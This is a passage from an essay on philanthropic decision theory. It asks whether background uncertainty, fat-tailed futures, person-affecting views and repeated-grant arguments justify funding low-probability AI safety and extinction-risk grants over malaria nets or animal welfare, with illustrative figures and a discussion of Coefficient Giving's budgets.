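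The post then supposes that the benefit falls off exponentially as futures get more valuable, which makes the change in the chance of a 10^52-life future practically zero. It is hard to see why the benefit should follow that curve. When doctors save a patient from bleeding to death, she usually regains roughly the prospects of other people her age, and Thorstad models humanity in the same way. The analogy fails if the danger keeps returning. If researchers stop one dangerous AI system and somebody builds another the following year, they have gained only a year, so a donor should ask whether a project would help solve the problem or just delay it.

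The effects of other work might also last longer than its critics assume. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests the claim that extinction matters most because it prevents all later generations, and finds that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. In a later summary, Alexandrie and Eden say that the long-run argument relies on the population partly recovering after a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

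Suppose the population grows in proportion to its present size, so that it never makes up for lost lives. Saving 200 of the eight billion people alive now would then make every later generation larger by 200 in eight billion, or 2.5 × 10^-8. Lowering the risk of extinction by 2.5 × 10^-8 would add the same amount to the expected size of every later generation. The size of the future cancels out, so the grant does more good than saving the 200 people only if its chance of preventing extinction is above 2.5 × 10^-8. In the other kind of model, land or energy limits the population, which grows back to the limit after any loss short of extinction. Saving 200 people then makes no difference to the number alive in a thousand years, so preventing extinction again seems to have a long-term effect that saving lives now doesn't.

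The truth is probably somewhere in between. Parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, and a limit that holds on Earth may not hold in space. But a donor who multiplies the value of a grant by thousands of future generations should at least ask whether the children saved by malaria nets will have descendants too. If those descendants are counted, a grant with a one-in-a-million chance of success still does 40 times as much good as the nets, but if the chance is one in ten billion, the nets do 250 times as much good as the grant.

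### What if the expected value is undefined?

Every calculation so far assumes that the future has an expected value, but Wilkinson describes a future that doesn't. In it, civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of space eventually cuts them off from one another, so a disaster in one can no longer reach the rest. In any period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding another, and nobody knows whether life in the average cluster will be happy or miserable.

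If founding and dying out are equally likely, then for large totals, the probability density of the total number of years lived by all the clusters falls in proportion to the −3/2 power of that total. Doubling the total divides the density by about 2.8, which is too slow a decline for the average to be finite. Totals between one and two trillion add about 1.4 times as much to the average as totals between half a trillion and one trillion, and each further doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before. Since the clusters might be happy or miserable, the donor's expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, so it is undefined.

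Wilkinson uses a simpler distribution with the same key properties, which he calls the *Aquila game*. If a donor gives this distribution any probability above zero, however small, her overall estimate has no expected value either. She could avoid this by assuming that the value of the future has a maximum, but the expected value would then depend almost entirely on the maximum she chose. If the tails fall as slowly as in the cluster model, and the good tail outweighs the bad one, raising the maximum a hundredfold makes the expected value about ten times larger.

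The argument from background uncertainty works only if the probability distribution has tails at least as heavy as exponential ones. Exponential tails give a finite average, but the heavier tails that Tarsney derives from cosmology make the expected volume of the universe infinite. A donor who relies on those heavier tails can't calculate the expected value of the whole world.

She may not need to, because if two options share the same background, she can compare them by the difference between them. A rule that goes back to Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* lines up the two options percentile by percentile and averages the gaps. If a payoff is independent of the background and has an expected value of m, the average gap is m, even if the background has no expected value. So fat tails elsewhere in the universe don't stop her from evaluating choices like buying malaria nets.

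They cause problems in humanity's own future because preventing extinction changes the chance that the Aquila game takes place, and Relative Expectation Theory can't compare a higher chance of it with a lower one. Wilkinson's solution is to ignore the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability at each end, take the average gap between the options over the rest, and find what that average approaches as the ignored probability shrinks to zero. If the good and bad futures mirror each other exactly, this gives the game a value of zero, which seems right.

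Otherwise, the results are extreme. If the game is even slightly tilted towards good futures, any increase in the chance of survival outweighs any finite number of lives saved today. If it is slightly tilted towards bad ones, the same increase is worse than doing nothing. A donor who lowered her estimate of the chance of a good future from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent would go from wanting to spend everything on preventing extinction to wanting to spend nothing on it. Wilkinson accepts that giving the future such priority is surprising, and suspects that any faithful extension of expected value will do the same. A donor could instead score outcomes on a curve that flattens in both directions, so that enormous goods and evils count for less than their full size. The outcomes would then have an average again, but the flattening would also make her willing to gamble with the worst disasters.

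Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can't make this kind of grant dominate doing nothing, however wide that uncertainty is. To dominate, the grant must not raise the chance that the world's total value falls below any given level. When that level is far below zero, the grant prevents the fall only if the rest of the universe is already dreadful and humanity's future turns out well, which requires two unlikely things at once. The grant causes the fall whenever humanity's future is dreadful enough by itself. With tails this heavy, the chance of that shrinks so slowly at lower levels that it eventually exceeds the chance of the grant preventing the fall. This may happen only at absurdly low levels that would hardly matter to an ordinarily cautious person, but strict dominance must hold at every level.

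### Animals as a rival cause

Animal welfare is another alternative to AI work, alongside global health. Rethink Priorities points out that maximising expected value can favour helping shrimp and insects over helping people. These animals are less likely to be conscious, but there are so many of them that even a small chance of consciousness may be enough to give them priority. Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". The argument for prioritising future people uses much the same reasoning, so someone who relies on large numbers there can't easily dismiss them here.

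On Duffy's expected-value scores, campaigns to get hens out of cages do about 60 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. They do twice as much good as the conservative extinction-risk project if its effects are shorter-lived, but the project does about 30 times as much good as the campaigns if its effects last longer. Rethink Priorities reached a similar result when it counted only the next few generations, finding that plausible extinction-risk work was competitive with work for animals and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health.

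Risk neutrality doesn't automatically favour AI work. If a campaign for hens does 63 times as much good as malaria nets, spending $1 million on it is worth about 12,600 human lives. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so it is the worse choice unless later generations count too. Someone who doubts that a hen's suffering matters that much will rank the two differently because of her view of hens, not her attitude to risk.

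The background argument is also harder to apply to helping shrimp. The benefit depends on whether small animals are conscious, and so does much of the background value, since most animals that have ever lived were small. If their lives have mostly been bad, helping shrimp does more good in scenarios where the background is worse, so a cautious donor should value it at more than its expected value.

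### Counting only people alive today

A donor can reject every claim about distant generations and still care about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point for people who see little or no value in creating happy people. Friedman and colleagues make it through their sceptic, who can't see why anyone is discussing the year 3022 if the danger is in the next few decades. (They put the loss at 28 billion healthy life-years, but seven billion people with 40 years left to live would lose 280 billion.)

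For this donor, the grant breaks even with the charity at the one-in-40-million chance (2.5 × 10^-8) worked out at the start. That is the same as paying $400 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point. The far future no longer affects the comparison, so the result depends on how much the money lowers the risk.

Published guesses fall on both sides of the threshold. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and one by Millett and Snyder-Beattie for biosecurity spending. The post about the missing pen gives the median of several proposed standards for judging existential-risk grants.

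| Basis for the estimate | Chance that $1 million prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier AI illustration ($10 billion per point) | 10^-6 | 8,000 |
| Median proposed standard for grants | 2.2 × 10^-7 | 1,700 |
| Todd | 10^-7 | 800 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | 8 × 10^-10 | 6 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest risk | 6.4 × 10^-14 | 0.0005 |
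| Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic figure | 2 × 10^-14 | 0.0002 |

None of these figures is a measurement, and the second is a standard for grants to meet, not evidence that they meet it. Friedman and colleagues' sceptic adds that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans. A donor might sensibly divide the more hopeful figures by ten. The AI illustration would still support the case for this work, with 800 expected lives against 200, but Todd's estimate would not.

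If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next few years, a $400 billion programme would have to remove a tenth of that risk to save as many lives per dollar as malaria nets. If the chance is 1 per cent, the programme would have to remove all of it. A higher present risk therefore strengthens this version of the case. In Thorstad's model, a high risk also shortens the future that people are trying to save, but this version counts only the lives of people who already exist.

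The catastrophe also has to come fairly soon. In a simple population with equal numbers of people at every age up to 80, where everyone dies at 80, people would lose an average of 40 years each if extinction happened today. If it happened in 20 years, the same people would lose an average of 22.5 years each, because some would have died by then and the rest would be older. If it happened in 50 years, they would lose an average of fewer than six. A donor who counts only people alive today should therefore care much more about AI if she expects dangerous systems in the 2030s than if she expects them in the 2070s.

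Governments usually pay far more than $5,000 to save a life, so spending on catastrophe prevention is much easier for them to justify. A country with 300 million citizens that would spend $5 million to prevent one death should be willing to spend up to $15 trillion to lower its citizens' risk of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued along these lines that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to longtermism. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a donor, because she could instead give to a charity that saves lives a thousand times more cheaply.

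The background argument works almost as well with the smaller prize. With a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, the grant dominates the charity at practically the same background width as it would with an unlimited prize, because eight billion lives is already far more than that width. An impartial donor who believes the one-in-a-million figure should therefore choose the grant even if she leaves out every future generation.

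## How should funders and strategists use the argument?

A funder can test a proposal by asking five questions, and an early answer may save her from asking the rest.

1. Does the grant do more good in expectation than the best other use of the money? The alternative may be a different AI grant instead of malaria nets. If the grant does less good, she can stop, because background uncertainty then favours the alternative.
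2. Is she cautious about how the world goes, or about what her own grant achieves? She might ask her trustees how they would feel if their grant failed and somebody else's prevented the catastrophe. If they would be nearly as pleased as if their own had worked, their caution is about the world. Otherwise, the argument gives them no reason to change.
3. How many certain lives, s, would she give up, and what is the grant's chance of success, p? The background's interquartile range has to be at least about s/p. If that is below a billion lives, Tarsney's minimum is enough. Up to about 10^11, uncertainty about past human lives could supply the width, and up to about 10^16, uncertainty about past animals could. Beyond that she is relying on life elsewhere.
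4. What harm could the grant do? She can subtract a chance of causing the catastrophe from the chance of preventing it. A chance of bringing about a terrible future is harder to offset, and usually requires a background on the same scale as the future at stake.
5. Would she still want the grant to succeed if she learned that life nearly everywhere else was miserable? If not, its payoff is linked to the background in a way that can justify caution.

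If a grant passes all five, an impartial funder can't reasonably refuse it on grounds of risk. If it passes only the first, it may still be her best option, but she can reasonably decline it.

She should spend most of her time on p, which affects both the expected value and the width she needs. Later dangers or other people's work can cancel a project's effect. The blogger JKM (2023), in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, therefore suggests looking for events that fix the course of the future, such as the development of human-level AI, because there may be only one chance to influence them.

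### Three grants

Suppose each grant costs $1 million, and the alternative is malaria nets that save 200 people. The remaining inputs are illustrative, but some can start from published guesses. Clatterbuck's *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) says that in surveys, researchers typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of existential risk per $1 billion. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so if every dollar contributed equally, $1 million would have between a 10^-8 and a 10^-6 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

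| | Alignment research | Air filtration | Speculative project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved from ordinary disease | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Certain lives given up | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Net chance of preventing extinction | 9 × 10^-8 | 10^-8 | 10^-14 |
| Expected lives saved, counting only people alive today | 720 | 230 | 0.00008 |
| Background width needed (Laplace IQR) | 3 billion | 11 billion | 3 × 10^16, if the future is vast |

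The alignment grant has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-100-million chance of causing one. It passes the first question even if later generations don't count, and the width it needs is only about three times Tarsney's minimum. A higher chance of backfiring would quickly change this. Clatterbuck describes one of Duffy's scenarios, in which a project has a 20 per cent chance of having any effect, and that effect has a 55 per cent chance of being good. If good and bad effects were equally large, the expected harm would cancel more than four-fifths of the expected benefit.

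The fourth question is harder for this grant. Suppose 1% of the futures it rescues would be terrible, and 10^17 lives are at stake either way. The background's width would then have to be about 3 × 10^16 lives, ten million times the width needed before. A funder who doubts that her background is that wide could still support the work for its expected value.

A funder who is cautious about her own contribution has a simpler reason to refuse. If she is as mildly cautious as Pettigrew's agent and counts only people alive today, she values a one-in-ten-million chance of saving everyone at about a quarter of a life, even if the work can't backfire.

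Air filtration shows why it helps if a project does some good whatever happens. Its chance of preventing extinction would save 80 people in expectation, and its effect on ordinary disease would save 150. Neither benefit alone matches the 200 people the nets would save, but together they save 230. By choosing filters, the funder also gives up only 50 certain lives, so the threshold for p is a quarter of what it would be if filters did nothing about ordinary disease. If they saved 200 people from ordinary disease, she could justify choosing them without any background uncertainty.

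Clatterbuck rates air filtration and protective equipment as the safest of the biosecurity projects she compares, since it is hard to see how either could make a deadly pandemic more likely. She ranks technology for quickly producing new vaccines next, because it could also make viruses easier to engineer. She worries most about laboratories that create or search for dangerous viruses to prepare for them, because the results could reach someone who wants to use them. A cautious funder therefore can't learn much about a project's risks from knowing that it is meant to prevent pandemics.

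The speculative project could be a plan for governing other solar systems, with a 10^-14 chance of averting a permanent catastrophe. It has a higher expected value than malaria nets only if at least 2 × 10^16 lives are at stake. To conclude that it dominates the nets, the funder would also have to be almost certain that animals matter morally or that somebody lives elsewhere in the universe.

She can usually reject this project without considering other planets. If the alignment grant is available and prevents the same kind of catastrophe, it does nine million times as much good in expectation. It is also hard to tell whether the project's expected value is positive, because nobody could rule out a 2 × 10^-14 chance of equal harm, which would make it worse than doing nothing. The width of the background would matter only if the speculative project offered something that no ordinary grant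 could. Rethink Priorities mentions trying to interact with the multiverse or improve the welfare of protons as examples of what someone maximizing pure expected value might do.

### Should a funder judge risk one grant at a time?

A foundation makes hundreds of grants, so it might expect its good and bad luck to even out. Zhao illustrates this with a disease that has infected 1,000 people. An official can save 400 of them for certain, or take an even chance of saving all 1,000 or nobody. Many people would save the 400. But if a hundred officials faced this choice and all took the risk, with independent results, they would save 50,000 people on average instead of 40,000. The chance of saving fewer than 40,000 would be less than 3 per cent.

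Zhao argues that an agent should choose the policy she would want for the whole series of choices and stick to it, even on days when she would prefer the safe option. He argues similarly that each member of a group should follow the rule that all members would want everyone to follow.

Zhao accepts that his argument doesn't apply when somebody has only a few choices left, or when one choice has much larger stakes than all the others. The results must also be independent. If a single coin toss settled all hundred cases, repeating the gamble would only raise the stakes.

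Even when the results are independent, a risk-averse donor may need a very long series of gambles before she prefers them to the safe option. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $50 either to cure one person of blindness or to take a one-in-100 chance of curing 101. If she values the total number cured by its square root, she prefers the gamble only after about 2,540 repetitions, or about 5,060 if she uses a logarithm. For Buchak's agent with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives 11 repetitions, but Buchak's formula gives about 320,000.

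Wilkinson also points out that people face some of their most important choices only once. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the development of the contraceptive pill. A philanthropist writing her will is in a similar position, because she will make few later choices that could average out the risk.

Grants to prevent extinction are much less suited to averaging than any of these. If each grant has an independent probability p of success, a funder has to make about 1/p grants to expect one success. If p is one in ten million, that means ten million grants, which would cost $10 trillion at $1 million each. A programme that made 200 grants a year would take 50,000 years to make them all, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none had succeeded.

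The grants aren't independent, because they are all aimed at the same catastrophe. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, all the grants together can't have more than a 10 per cent chance of preventing it. So making more grants can't raise the expected number of prevented catastrophes to one.

The long-run argument works better for intermediate goals, such as training researchers or changing a law. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of creating an important new organisation. She can expect ten successes, and the chance that none succeeds is about one in 28,500.

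Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes one such success. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from a first cohort of five fellows to several cohorts of around 100 people a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving can find promising organisations early. It is much weaker evidence about whether their research will prevent a catastrophe, and even many more successes of this kind wouldn't remove that doubt.

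Tarsney's argument can apply even to a choice a donor makes only once, because the rest of the universe can supply the background uncertainty. Wilkinson notes that his own results come from the same effect, with the donor's other risky choices as the background. An impartial funder should therefore judge risk by how a grant changes her chances of reaching each level of total value. The proportion of her grants that succeed may help her evaluate her staff, but it isn't a good measure of the risk she is taking with the world.

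### Other reasons to spread money

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides its money between four "worldviews", which prioritize global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a moral outlook that includes animals. Its *Worldview Diversification* argues that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because there is no philanthropic equivalent of going bankrupt, and it justifies the split for reasons other than caution.

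Coefficient Giving generally divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, mainly because of moral uncertainty. It doubts that the suffering of animals, the welfare of people alive today and the survival of humanity can be compared on a common scale, and it accepts that dividing money this way won't maximise impact by any single standard. Tarsney's argument can't override this policy, because it applies only if the funder adds everything up into one total. At most, it could help the funder choose within a single worldview, for example between two ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Zhao acknowledges that his argument doesn't help either, because the true moral theory is the same on every occasion and so repeated choices don't average out the uncertainty.

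Diminishing returns are another reason to divide money, even for a funder who is sure of her values and indifferent to risk. A report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, suggests that a wave of new giving could raise the marginal cost of saving a child's life from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. At $15,000 a life, $1 million saves about 67 children instead of 200, so a long shot needs only a third of its former chance of success to be as good a use of the money.

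A funder may also spread her money across causes to learn. In its 2016 post on the subject, Coefficient Giving said that working in many causes would bring its actual impact closer to its expected impact over the long run, which could make its work easier to evaluate. It also wants to be able to move money quickly if its views change. These benefits raise expected value, so they remain good reasons to diversify however uncertain we are about the rest of the universe.

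The same is true of keeping an organisation running and keeping its donors' trust. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures, in 2025, and some of them might leave after a run of failures they couldn't understand. For a small charity, losing its donors would be much like going bankrupt. Accountability can also affect what funders do with their gains. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it would donate any equity from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would keep no financial interest in those companies.

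Uncertainty about decision theory is a partial exception, because background uncertainty can remove some of the reason it gives to diversify. Rethink Priorities suspects that diversifying is a good rule of thumb when it is unsure which decision theory is right. It thinks a funder might need over 90 per cent confidence in one theory, or in a group of theories that agree, before her doubts about the others stopped affecting her choices. But when background uncertainty is wide and independent, expected value and Buchak's theory agree about small gambles, so a funder needn't split her money just because she is unsure which of the two is right. She still has a reason to split it if she gives weight to theories about her own contribution.

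### What large funders cite and spend

Neither of these policies uses background uncertainty to set a budget. Coefficient Giving's explanation of its worldviews doesn't mention it. Rethink Priorities cites *Exceeding Expectations* in a note to its statement on risk, as a possible way to keep most of the benefits of maximizing expected value without having to fund projects like the one for protons. But the statement doesn't discuss how much value the rest of the universe might contain, or use Tarsney's threshold to compare grants. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model lets donors enter their own estimates of how much risk a project removes and choose among settings for risk aversion.

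Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI safety work without relying on the argument. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. At the illustrative rate, each $1 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so $157 million has about a one-in-64,000 chance. Counting only people alive today, that would save about 126,000 lives in expectation, compared with about 31,000 from spending the same money on malaria nets at $5,000 a life.

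In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said it had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was "spreading our bets" across projects that would be useful in many possible futures. It warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because it also wanted to help start organisations that could use more money later. By July, the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes* was quoting Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, as saying that budgets were "surging" in every category. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

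Near-term work is growing too. According to the forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Coefficient Giving has sent about $1 billion to GiveWell, including $175 million for 2026. The post also lists several other AI safety funders, among them Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Much more money may come from AI companies and their staff. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on these companies' stock market listings. But not all of the new philanthropy will go to safety. According to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026), Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approve, and the fund may address job losses, among other issues. An argument about risk may matter most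 to newly wealthy donors who have not settled on a giving policy.

### How much should the argument move a budget?

The argument can only remove a discount that a funder applies to a grant because success is unlikely. It can't raise the grant's value above its expected value, so its effect on her budget depends on how large that discount was.

Suppose a funder has $1 billion to divide between AI safety and global health, and that doubling the spending on either cause halves the good done by the next dollar. She thinks that with equal spending, the next dollar for AI safety would do three times as much good in expectation as the next dollar for global health. But she divides that estimate by three because the AI safety work will probably achieve nothing, so she gives each cause $500 million. If the argument persuades her to drop this discount, she should give AI safety $750 million and global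 health $250 million. A funder who had never applied the discount would not change her allocation.

The case for relying heavily on the argument is that such discounts may be common and may lead impartial funders to choose dominated options. If many funders apply the same mistaken discount, their errors add up, and the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes. The distance of the lives in the background is a poor reason to ignore them, because impartial funders already claim to care about the total.

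The case for relying on the argument only lightly is that funders disagree much more about other things, such as how valuable the future is and how large p is. These estimates are a bigger problem for a funder than her attitude to risk. Clatterbuck describes models by Arvo Muñoz Morán in which humanity's future is 110 million times as valuable if the danger soon passes and value grows with the cube of time as it is if risk and value stay constant. Estimates of p also vary by many powers of ten. Clatterbuck says that working on these comparisons made her more averse to ambiguity, because so much of the value depended on whether a chance was one in a hundred thousand, one in a million or one in a billion.

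The argument may also be of little use to the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. The funder already accepts that philanthropists should take big risks for greater expected impact, and it divides its money between worldviews for reasons that don't depend on risk. The argument is more useful to a trustee who agrees that an alignment grant has the higher expected value but wants to reject it because it will probably fail.

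If a grant has a chance of success of about 10^-7 or better and no serious risk of leading to a terrible future, an impartial funder should drop the discount, even if that moves hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument only requires her uncertainty about the rest of the world to span a few billion lives, and she would need very unusual confidence to have less uncertainty than that. With chances near 10^-10, the answer starts to depend on what animals' lives are worth and whether anyone lives on other planets. A new estimate of either could reverse the answer, and grantees can't plan around a budget that changes with each estimate. She would do better to fund research that narrows the range for p, or to look for projects like air filtration that save lives whether or not they prevent extinction.
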